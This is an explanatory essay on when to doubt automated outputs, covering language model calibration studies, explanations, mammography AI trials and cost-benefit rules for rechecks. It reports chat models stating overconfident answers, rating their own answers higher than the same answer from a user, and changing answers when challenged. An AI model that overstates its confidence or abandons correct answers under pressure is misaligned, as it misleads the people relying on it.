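People can also be right to doubt an output and still replace it with something worse. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people without specialist knowledge answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a language model's answer. They chose a different answer about 18% of the time. The model was right on only 39% of those questions, compared with about half overall, so their disagreement was a sign of error. But their own answers to those questions were right only 33% of the time.

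Correcting errors can also make people too doubtful. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed people a system that draws boxes around objects in photographs. Participants who redrew the boxes rated the system as less accurate than participants who only marked each output right or wrong. All of them thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed.

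### A case unlike those in the tests

A good test record is weak evidence of how a system will perform on kinds of cases the test left out. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a program that sorts messages from online discussion groups by whether they are about atheism or Christianity. It was right on 94% of test messages from the same groups, but on only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would have scored 50%.

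A radiologist can apply this sign without knowing how the aid works, provided she knows which patients it was tested on. Suppose the aid is wrong for 100 of her 1,000 patients. Fifty of the 1,000 have metal implants, which nobody in the tests had, and the aid is wrong for 20 of those 50. If she re-examines them, she will find 20 errors, whereas re-examining 50 random patients would reveal about 5. This sign won't help her find the other 80 errors, which are in patients who look ordinary.

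Software can help identify which outputs to doubt. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) introduced a "trust score" based on a case's position relative to other data points. On data with a low or moderate number of dimensions, the score identified suspect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. A raw scan has a dimension for every pixel, so this result may not apply to the radiologist's work.

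Chatbot users are in a worse position because they rarely know what a company tested. They can notice that a question is obscure, very recent or oddly specific, but they can only guess whether the tests covered questions like it.

### Low stated confidence

Some systems attach a probability to each answer. If the probabilities are calibrated, answers given with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time.

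Calibration alone doesn't help users find errors. A chatbot that is right on 80 of 100 questions and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which 20 answers are wrong. Another chatbot might report 99% confidence in its 80 right answers and 95% in its 20 wrong ones. It would be badly overconfident, but a user who learned to doubt any answer below 97% would catch every error.

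Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found something between the two. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, state a probability for each, and then attempt them. The researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
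|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The average forecast chance of success was 61.7%, but the model solved only 10.3% of the problems. The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. How well the forecasts rank problems is uncertain, though, because there were only nine successes. The forecasts were also made before the attempt, and a model might judge a finished answer better.

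#### Measurements on ordinary questions

Models seem to do better on questions with known answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On average, the models gave 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The models' calibration differed greatly between easy and hard questions, which the nine-point gap does not show. Most models were underconfident on easy science questions but overconfident on logic puzzles. In one test, models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was close. The researchers checked these estimates against official life tables. For guesses within one year, the models' estimates averaged 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. Stated confidence is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where users most need a warning.

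The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, some of them newer, on 200 four-option questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random with 25% confidence scores 0.1875.

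Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing. That alone doesn't show poor calibration, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that was right half the time and always gave 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is also worse than random guessing. But a perfectly calibrated model can't have an expected score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show serious miscalibration. It was one of the newer models, so users can't assume that a recent model is well calibrated.

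The confidence that small models state can be much less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The probabilities that a model assigns internally to its next words separated right answers from wrong ones much better, but users seldom see them.

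#### Why chat models are overconfident

Language models are overconfident partly because of the training that turns them into chat assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after this training. When confidence was measured by the models' internal probabilities, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 6 to 22 percentage points, although the models became slightly more accurate.

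They also found that the models gave an answer higher confidence when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked. A user could therefore open a new chat, present the answer as her own and ask how likely it is to be right. This improved calibration in the experiments. But if confidence falls by the same amount for right and wrong answers, it won't help her tell which answers are right.

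### Confident and fluent wording

Chatbots usually don't give a numerical confidence with their answers, so users judge confidence from the wording. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well this works by asking participants to read a model's answers with their usual explanations and estimate the chance that each was right. Participants gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only 59–60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, so the wording left out useful information that the models had.

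Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly reports that evaluators spotted fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

Confident phrases also persuade people. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual people answered very hard geography questions with the help of an AI. They relied on confidently worded answers between 55% and 79% of the time, depending on the language. This is sensible only if confident wording goes with accuracy, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct. Readers also take an unhedged statement as confident, so a chatbot can mislead them without claiming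 to be sure.

Better wording could help people decide when to doubt an answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were less confident in models' answers when the models wrote "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but they didn't answer the questions any more accurately themselves.

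However, hesitant wording in a model's written reasoning may not mean that the model has low confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that phrases such as "wait perhaps" went with higher confidence in one reasoning model. Confidence depended more on how the model phrased its reasoning than on whether the reasoning was accurate.

### Different answers to the same question

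If a chatbot gives two incompatible answers to the same factual question, at least one is wrong. Asking again in a new chat is an easy way to check for such contradictions, and it works best on details that the model makes up anew each time.

Asking a model the same question twice doesn't expose errors that the model repeats. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It always gets 80 right, always gives the same wrong answer to 10, and gives a different wrong answer each time to the other 10. Asking everything twice exposes only that last group. Of the 90 consistent answers, 10 are still wrong, so the error rate falls only from 20% to 11%. Asking again is useless with a scan aid that always gives the same output for the same image.

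Consistency can also reassure people too much. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier work in which people responded more to whether a model's answers were consistent than to whether they were correct.

Language models often change their answers when a user challenges them, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) notes. A change after "are you sure?" may therefore be only a reaction to the challenge. A different answer to the same neutral question in a new chat is better evidence of error.

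### An explanation that reveals an irrelevant basis

The program that sorted messages about atheism and Christianity failed on web pages because it had learned the wrong cues. Ribeiro and colleagues found this with LIME, a method they invented for explaining single outputs of any classifier. For a text, LIME works roughly as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text with different words removed.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record its output.
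3. Fit a simple weighted sum of the words to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily.
4. Show the user the words with the largest weights.

For one message, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

The researchers also trained a version without many of these misleading words. It scored lower on the original test (88.6% against 94%) but higher on the web pages (69.0% against 57.3%), so anyone who compared only the original test scores would have chosen the worse program. People with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better one after seeing explanations.

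An output can be right even if the system based it on something irrelevant. The word "Posting" was an excellent clue to which group a message came from, so the program was usually right about messages that contained it. It failed on messages without the word, just as a scan aid that has learned to recognise one scanner's mark fails on scans without that mark.

A sensible basis doesn't show that an output is right, either. In another example from Ribeiro and colleagues, an image classifier labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME showed that it had relied on the fretboard. They say this should increase trust in the classifier even though the label was wrong. That may be reasonable for the classifier in general, but a user who wanted to know what type of guitar this was would be misled.

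#### Whether explanations help people reject errors

Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a deliberately bad classifier that labelled any animal in snow a wolf and any other animal a husky. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its outputs, two of them wrong. After the students saw explanations of the outputs, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

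This shows that explanations can help people who have studied machine learning notice a bad cue. But the students never judged a good classifier, so their trust may have dropped partly because they saw explanations at all, regardless of what the explanations showed.

Peters and Visser complain that researchers have mostly valued explanations for increasing trust and have neglected their use in identifying wrong outputs. According to Visser and colleagues, the evidence that explanations increase trust is mixed. One possible reason is that explanations sometimes reveal faults.

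Unlike LIME's explanations, a chatbot's explanation gives reasons why the answer would be correct, which needn't reflect how the model arrived at it. A chatbot that had learned to rely on a cue as bad as "Posting" could still justify its answer with a sensible paragraph about theology.

Kim and colleagues tested such explanations on 308 people, who answered difficult yes-or-no style questions with help from an imaginary model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

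| What came with the answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People followed bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so they did not help people reject errors. They could still make people more accurate overall. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would get about 63% of questions right without explanations and 72% with them, because they would accept more of the right answers. This gain would come from less under-reliance, though over-reliance would also increase.

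Self-contradictory explanations did help people reject wrong answers. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

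Adding sources was the only change that clearly led participants to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. The sources were all real and relevant, which users can't take for granted with a chatbot. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, so they couldn't tell whether the sources supported the answer.

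## Working out whether a second opinion or a further test is worth its cost

A radiologist who doubts an automated system's output can ask a colleague to read the scan, or order a test that gathers new evidence, such as a biopsy. Both take time and money, and both can introduce errors. Decision theorists measure what such a check is worth by its *value of information*, the most a person should be willing to pay for it before deciding.

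A check has no value for a decision if the person making it would do the same thing whatever the check showed. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter in a book on assessing medical technology, gives the example of a patient with typical angina, which is chest pain brought on by exertion. He has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease before any test. An abnormal exercise test would raise this to 98%, and a normal one would lower it to 76%. Most physicians would begin treatment at 76%, so they would treat him after either result and don't need the test to make the diagnosis.

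The same test could be useful for a patient whose chance of disease is 30%. An abnormal result would raise it to 67%, and a normal one would lower it to about 13%. A physician who treats anyone above 50% would treat this patient only if the result was abnormal.

### Between treating and waiting

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer expressed this idea as two probabilities of disease. A physician should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the *testing threshold*, treat without testing if it is above the *test-treatment threshold*, and test if it is between the two. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

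The range between them can change greatly with the patient's condition. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a 2023 review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, includes thresholds that Boyles and colleagues estimated from clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases of patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, testing made sense if the chance of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable one, the range was 0.08% to 23%. A missed diagnosis does more harm to a very ill patient, so a slight suspicion justifies a test and a moderate one justifies treatment without testing.

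### Rechecking a patient the aid has cleared

To apply this to the scan aid, suppose that it clears a patient and the radiologist must decide whether to send her home or have a colleague recheck the scan. The decision depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the clear result is a miss
- *s*, the share of such misses that the check catches
- *L*, the net loss from a miss, meaning how much worse off an ill patient is if the hospital sends her home than if it finds her illness
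- *c*, the cost of the check
- *f*, the share of healthy patients for whom the check raises a false alarm
- *F*, the cost of a false alarm

The check prevents a loss only if the patient is ill and the check catches it, so its expected benefit is *p* × *s* × *L*. The hospital pays *c* every time. If the patient is healthy, there is also a chance *f* of a false alarm that costs *F*. The recheck is therefore better than sending her home if

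*p* × *s* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*.

In the running example, 5 of the 860 cleared patients are ill, so *p* is 0.58%. Suppose *L* is 1,000, *F* is 20, *c* is 2 and *f* is 5%. These costs are invented, and only their ratios matter. They make a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Check catches 80% of misses | Check catches 30% of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 5/860 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 4.65 | 5/860 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 1.74 |
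| Cost | 2 + 855/860 × 0.05 × 20 = 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Net | +1.66 | −1.25 |

At these costs, the recheck is worth doing if it catches 80% of the aid's misses but not if it catches 30%, and the break-even point is just over half. A colleague who finds 80% of tumours in general might still catch only 30% of those the aid missed, because she and the aid tend to overlook the same faint ones. Her overall accuracy is therefore the wrong figure to use for *s*.

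The hospital can reject some checks without knowing how accurate they are. Sending an average cleared patient home has an expected cost of 5.8 (5/860 × 1,000), so even a perfect check is worth at most that much per patient. Scanning all 860 patients at a cost of 10 each therefore can't be worthwhile.

#### When to skip the check and treat

The rule compares checking only with sending the patient home, but a physician can also treat her straight away. This matters for the patient whose symptoms left her with a 2.7% chance of disease after the aid cleared her. If an alarm leads directly to treatment, *F* is also the cost of treating a healthy person, and the expected costs are as follows:

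| | Average cleared patient (0.58%) | Cleared patient with symptoms (2.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Send her home | 5.8 | 27.0 |
| Recheck that catches 80% of misses | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Recheck that catches 30% of misses | 7.1 | 21.9 |
| Treat her at once | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The better recheck is the best option for both patients. If only the weaker one is available, the hospital should send the average patient home and treat the one with symptoms at once. For her, the weaker recheck is better than being sent home, so it passes the rule, but it is worse than immediate treatment.

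Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds are the probabilities at which two of these options cost the same. At these costs, the better recheck is worth ordering when the patient's chance of disease is between 0.37% and 7.8%, and the weaker one only when it is between 1.0% and 2.4%. So the less informative a check is, the more uncertain the physician has to be before it is worth ordering.

de Rooij and colleagues give formulas for the thresholds that leave out the cost of the test. If the weaker recheck were free, its range would start at 0.33% and would include the average cleared patient. They warn that a costly or harmful test may not be worthwhile for patients just above the lower threshold, and she is such a patient.

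### Checking an alarm

Of the aid's 140 alarms, 95 are false. Suppose a second reader could cancel the alarms she disagrees with, and that this would remove 95% of the false alarms but also 20% of the true ones. A further test would remove 90% of the false alarms and only 1% of the true ones. Each costs 2.

| Per patient with an alarm | Second reader | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by removing false alarms | 95/140 × 0.95 × 20 = 12.9 | 95/140 × 0.90 × 20 = 12.2 |
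| Lost by removing true alarms | 45/140 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 64.3 | 45/140 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 3.2 |
| Cost of the check | 2 | 2 |
| Net | −53.4 | +7.0 |

The second reader would spare about 90 healthy patients from treatment, but she would also send home 9 ill ones, more than the 5 the aid missed by itself. The further test would spare slightly fewer healthy patients but send home only about one ill patient for every two groups of this size.

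This reader is as accurate as the colleague whose recheck was worthwhile. Both recognise 80% of ill patients and raise false alarms for 5% of healthy ones. But the reader's mistakes are more serious because she can cancel alarms, whereas the colleague could only add them. The reader's reviews would do more good than harm only if she wrongly cancelled fewer than about 3.4% of the true alarms.

Someone who doubts an automated system should choose a check that rarely makes the worse error. If missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, a hospital can let a moderately accurate reader add alarms but should require a much more sensitive test before anyone removes one.

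The advice reverses when false alarms do more harm than missed cases. Suppose a university's software flags 140 students for cheating and 95 of them are innocent. If punishing an innocent student does 1,000 units of harm and letting a cheat go does 20, a reviewer with the same error rates would prevent about 645 units per flagged student by clearing innocent students and add only 1.3 by clearing cheats. A vendor's assurance that a person reviews every alarm is therefore hard to judge without knowing which mistakes matter most and what the reviewer is allowed to change.

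### Checking only some of the outputs

The better recheck pays on average for the 860 cleared patients, but the hospital may gain more by rechecking only some of them. Suppose it can rank them by how likely they seem to be ill, and the top 200 include 4 of the 5 who are ill. Rechecking those 200 yields a net gain of about 2,600, compared with about 1,425 for rechecking everyone. The other 660 include only one patient who is ill, so rechecking them costs more than it gains.

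Breast screening is a good source of evidence on selective checking. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* notes that this adds to the strain on radiology services when qualified radiologists are scarce.

#### A large German study

The largest of the recent studies is *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists used AI software for 260,739 of the women. The software tagged some scans as normal before radiologists read them. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

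| | Radiologists rechecking after an AI alert | Radiologists reading scans the AI tagged as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,233 | 154,891 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Scans per cancer found | 11 | 7,745 |
| Recalls per cancer found | 2.7 | 95 |

At the invented costs used above, a recheck after an alert gains 91 and costs 5, while reading a scan that the AI tagged as normal gains 0.13 and costs 2.24. Those readings took 39 seconds on average, so radiologists spent about 84 hours on them for each cancer found, even if only one radiologist read each scan.

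A false alarm here leads to a recall for more imaging, not treatment, so it should do less harm relative to a miss. Ignoring reading time, having radiologists read the "normal" scans would be worthwhile if missing a cancer were more than about 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many people would probably accept that ratio, so the main argument against reading those scans is the time it takes radiologists.

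Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%. Compared with the group screened without AI, recalls would have been 15.0% lower and cancer detection 16.7% higher. In the actual study, detection was 17.6% higher than in that group.

The benefit of the alerts is uncertain for several reasons. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for scans it had already tagged as normal, so the comparison between the groups depends on a statistical correction. Employees of Vara, which makes the software, co-wrote the study. Of the 204 cancers found after alerts, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always progress, so finding one may prevent less harm than *L* represents. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and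 nobody will know how many of those were correct until the women have been followed for two or three years.

#### How far to extend the checks

A Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), used a much lower bar for suspicion. Two radiologists read the scans of 10,889 women as usual and found 106 cancers. The AI then flagged 1,345 scans that they had cleared. Radiologists looked at these again, usually for less than 30 seconds, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. The rechecks added 6% to the workload.

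That is 122 rechecks per cancer, compared with 11 in Germany, but at the invented costs they would still be well worth doing. Some rechecks may not be worthwhile, though, even if the average one is. With a stricter setting, the AI would have added 4% to the workload instead of 6% and found one fewer cancer. From these rounded figures, the looser setting seems to have required roughly 440 more rechecks and 10 more recalls to find that one cancer. At the invented costs, the extra rechecks and recalls would gain 1,000 and cost about 1,060. A hospital should lower its threshold for rechecking only until the next group of rechecks would cost more than it gains, even if the rechecks as a whole would still be worthwhile.

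#### Letting the system decide when to ask

In another arrangement, the AI decides the cases it is certain about and passes the rest to people. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a test of this on old Dutch screening scans. The AI was certain about 38% of them, and two radiologists had read the rest. This arrangement would have detected 6.6 cancers and led to 23.6 recalls per 1,000 scans, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 when two radiologists read every scan.

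Simulations like this use decisions that radiologists made before any AI was involved, so they assume that people decide the same way when they know an AI has declined to answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination, and the AI scored each condition separately. For one group of clinicians, the researchers replaced scores they knew were wrong, and a few that were right, with the message "the model defers to you".

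| Decisions where the AI was likely to mislead | Correct | Ill patients left untreated | Patients treated unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring removed the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra undertreatment. When the AI didn't mention a condition, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had ticked a box to confirm that it wasn't. Undertreatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by only 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference properly.

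This means that *s* in the checking rule can depend on how the person is asked to check. If a colleague who normally catches 69% of the aid's misses catches only 58% after hearing that the aid was unsure, the benefit of her recheck falls from 4.0 to 3.4, not far above its cost of 2.99. A hospital should therefore measure *s* under the conditions in which its staff will do the checks.

### What the rule leaves out

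#### Unknown probabilities

Hospitals rarely know *p*, because they would have to follow up cleared patients to find out how many are ill. A cautious hospital can use the highest plausible value given the data. *TRUST* (2026), which describes a method for dismissing low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, calculates an upper confidence bound on the share of dismissed scans that show cancer. If a hospital followed up the 860 cleared patients and found 5 who were ill, a one-sided 99% bound would put the true rate at no more than about 1.5%. At 1.5%, even the weaker recheck looks better than sending patients home, with a benefit of 4.5 against a cost of 2.99.

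But a decision-maker who wants the best average result should use her average estimate of *p*, since the benefit of a check rises in proportion to *p*. Using the upper bound deliberately errs towards checking, which can be reasonable for a new system, partly because the hospital also learns *p*, *s* and *f* from early checks. The rule includes only a check's effect on the current patient, so it undervalues the first few hundred checks of any system.

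Even a large trial may not show whether a check is worth its cost. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports on a randomised trial in Kenya in which GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. An independent panel judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans, and the tool cost 4 cents per patient. Treatment failures fell by 23%, but they were so rare that the difference wasn't statistically significant. One of the researchers said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, and this one covered nearly 10,000 visits.

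If preventing one treatment failure were worth $100, a check costing 4 cents would pay for itself by preventing one failure in every 2,500 visits. That would be two failures over the roughly 5,000 visits in which clinicians had the tool, far too few for the trial to detect, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that the tool isn't worth using. Its full cost also includes the time clinicians spend reading its warnings, which could easily be worth more than 4 cents.

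#### Delay and limited staff

A check can harm patients by making them wait. Suppose the test for patients with alarms takes two weeks, and the wait does 10 units of harm to each ill patient. That harm averages 3.2 units per patient tested, which reduces the net gain from 7.0 to 3.8. If the wait does more than about 22 units of harm to each ill patient, the hospital should treat everyone with an alarm at once.

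Other patients may wait too. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) points out that delays in reading images delay care, and that an AI with high sensitivity but low specificity can increase clinicians' workload. When a department is short of staff, an hour of rechecking takes the place of an hour of the radiologist's other work, which may be worth far more than her pay. She should then start with the checks that gain most per minute and stop when her time runs out, even if the remaining checks would pass the rule.

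#### Harms that are hard to price

The rule needs *L* and *F* in the same units, and people disagree about how bad each harm is. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the point at which treatment becomes worthwhile depends partly on how individual clinicians and patients weigh its risks and benefits, and that researchers have no agreed way to determine it.

The disagreement can be large. If no further check is available, it is rational to start treatment once the chance of disease reaches *F* ÷ (*F* + *L*). According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations based on the harms of tuberculosis and of its treatment put this threshold at about 2–3%, but most physicians say they wouldn't treat a patient whose chance of disease was below 20–50%. A threshold of 2% implies that leaving the disease untreated is 49 times as bad as treating a healthy person, while a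 threshold of 50% implies that the two are equally bad.

Physicians may be making a mistake, or they may be counting harms that the calculation omits. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that many clinicians find it worse to cause a death through needless treatment than to allow one by withholding treatment. When researchers in Rwanda included regret and financial cost in the calculation, the threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9%. Physicians there gave an intuitive threshold of 52.5%, which leaves much of the gap unexplained.

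Patients can also care about who makes the decision. Under the Dutch proposal, the AI alone would have decided 19% of recalls. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, told RSNA that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. A hospital could count this preference as a drawback of leaving the radiologist out, but it would have to guess how much weight to give it.

Whether a check is worthwhile can depend on what the patient values. Suppose that a patient whom the aid has cleared dreads needless treatment ten times as much as the calculation assumed, so that *F* is 200 for her. Treatment is then worthwhile for her only if her chance of being ill is above 16.7%. If the better recheck raises an alarm, that chance rises from 0.58% to only about 8.6%. She would decline treatment whatever the recheck showed, so there is no reason to order it.

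## Choosing the second opinion and acting on disagreement

A second opinion can correct an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose the hospital gets a second judgment on all 1,000 patients in the running example, from a judge as accurate as the scan aid (90% sensitivity and 90% specificity). The hospital's gain depends on how often this judge repeats the aid's mistakes. The table shows averages, so it includes fractions of patients.

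| Share of the aid's errors that the second judge repeats | Patients with two alarms | Ill patients among them | Ill patients cleared twice | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 140 | 45 (32%) | 5 | 0 |
| Half | 90 | 42.5 (47%) | 2.5 | 100 |
| One in ten | 50 | 40.5 (81%) | 0.5 | 180 |

If a judge is wrong about 10% of patients and makes *independent errors*, he is also wrong about 10% of the patients the aid got wrong. He therefore repeats one in ten of the aid's errors, and only by chance. Another judge may be just as accurate but add nothing because he repeats every error the aid makes.

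Independent judges also disagree the most, and their disagreements are hard to settle. Only 9 of the 180 disputed patients are ill, which is 5%, the same share as among all 1,000. So when two equally good judges contradict each other, the physician knows no more about whether the patient is ill than she did before either judge gave an opinion.

### Four sources of a second opinion

#### The same model, asked again

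Asking a language model the same question again helps only with errors it doesn't repeat, and its answers probably vary too little for this to help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which the programs a model wrote varied less than the programs it had learned from. Changing the model's settings or the prompt didn't fix this.

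#### Another model

To see how much a different model helps, Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The average across pairs of models was 60% on Helm, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random, and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 13% at random.

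Choosing a model from another company helps only a little. Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accurate models also tended to share errors, even across companies. On Helm, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

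These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two models fail on the same question, which matters just as much. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right, and give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both fail. If their errors overlap only by chance, both fail on 4 questions, and 3.6% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If both fail on 12, that share rises to 9.1%.

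Some of the measured agreement may also come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, researchers will count two good models that agree on the right answer as sharing a mistake. This would make accurate models in particular look more alike than they are. Still, Kim, Garg and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Both studies tested models older than today's best, so the exact figures may have changed, but neither gives any reason to expect better models to be more independent.

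Shared errors can also hurt people whom these systems judge. An applicant who fails one firm's screening in effect gets a second opinion when she applies to another. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the 20% may have suited the job badly, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

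#### A person who has seen the output

A radiologist may know things about the patient that diagnostic software doesn't, but her judgment can become less independent if she looks at the software's output first. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

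The radiologists may have learned that the software was good, or they may have stopped looking as hard. The rejection rate doesn't show which. Radiologists also differed greatly, with some rejecting half of the software's positive findings and others almost none. When radiologists diagnosed an embolism that the software had not found, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no embolism according to both the radiologist and the software. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have worked by then.

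#### A person who has not seen the output

An automated system's output can't sway a second reader who hasn't seen it, but she may still make the same mistakes because she is looking at the same image. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 old mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. The software had a sensitivity of 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. But it found only 25% of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screenings in women the programme had cleared.

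If the software's errors had been independent of the readers' errors, we would expect it to find about the same share of the cancers they missed as of all cancers. Shared errors do not account for all of the shortfall, since some interval cancers may have been too small for anyone to see at screening. Even 25% is useful, because the human readers had missed these cancers.

A reader who hasn't seen the system's output therefore seems the best of the four sources, if the hospital can spare one. The physician can get some of the same benefit without a second reader by recording her own opinion before she looks at the system's.

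### When the physician and the system disagree

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" for medical AI. The physician first makes a diagnosis and then consults the system. If the system agrees, her diagnosis stands. If it disagrees, she consults another physician. They argue that a physician who faces a dissenting opinion has a greater burden to justify her decision, whether she overrides that opinion or adopts it, and that agreement creates no such burden.

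*Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) acknowledges that a physician might be tempted to look at the system's diagnosis first and make her own match it. It suggests either a system that only reacts to a diagnosis the physician has already made, or an appeal to physicians' ethics. The technical fix seems much more dependable, especially on a busy ward.

#### Whether agreement should end the matter

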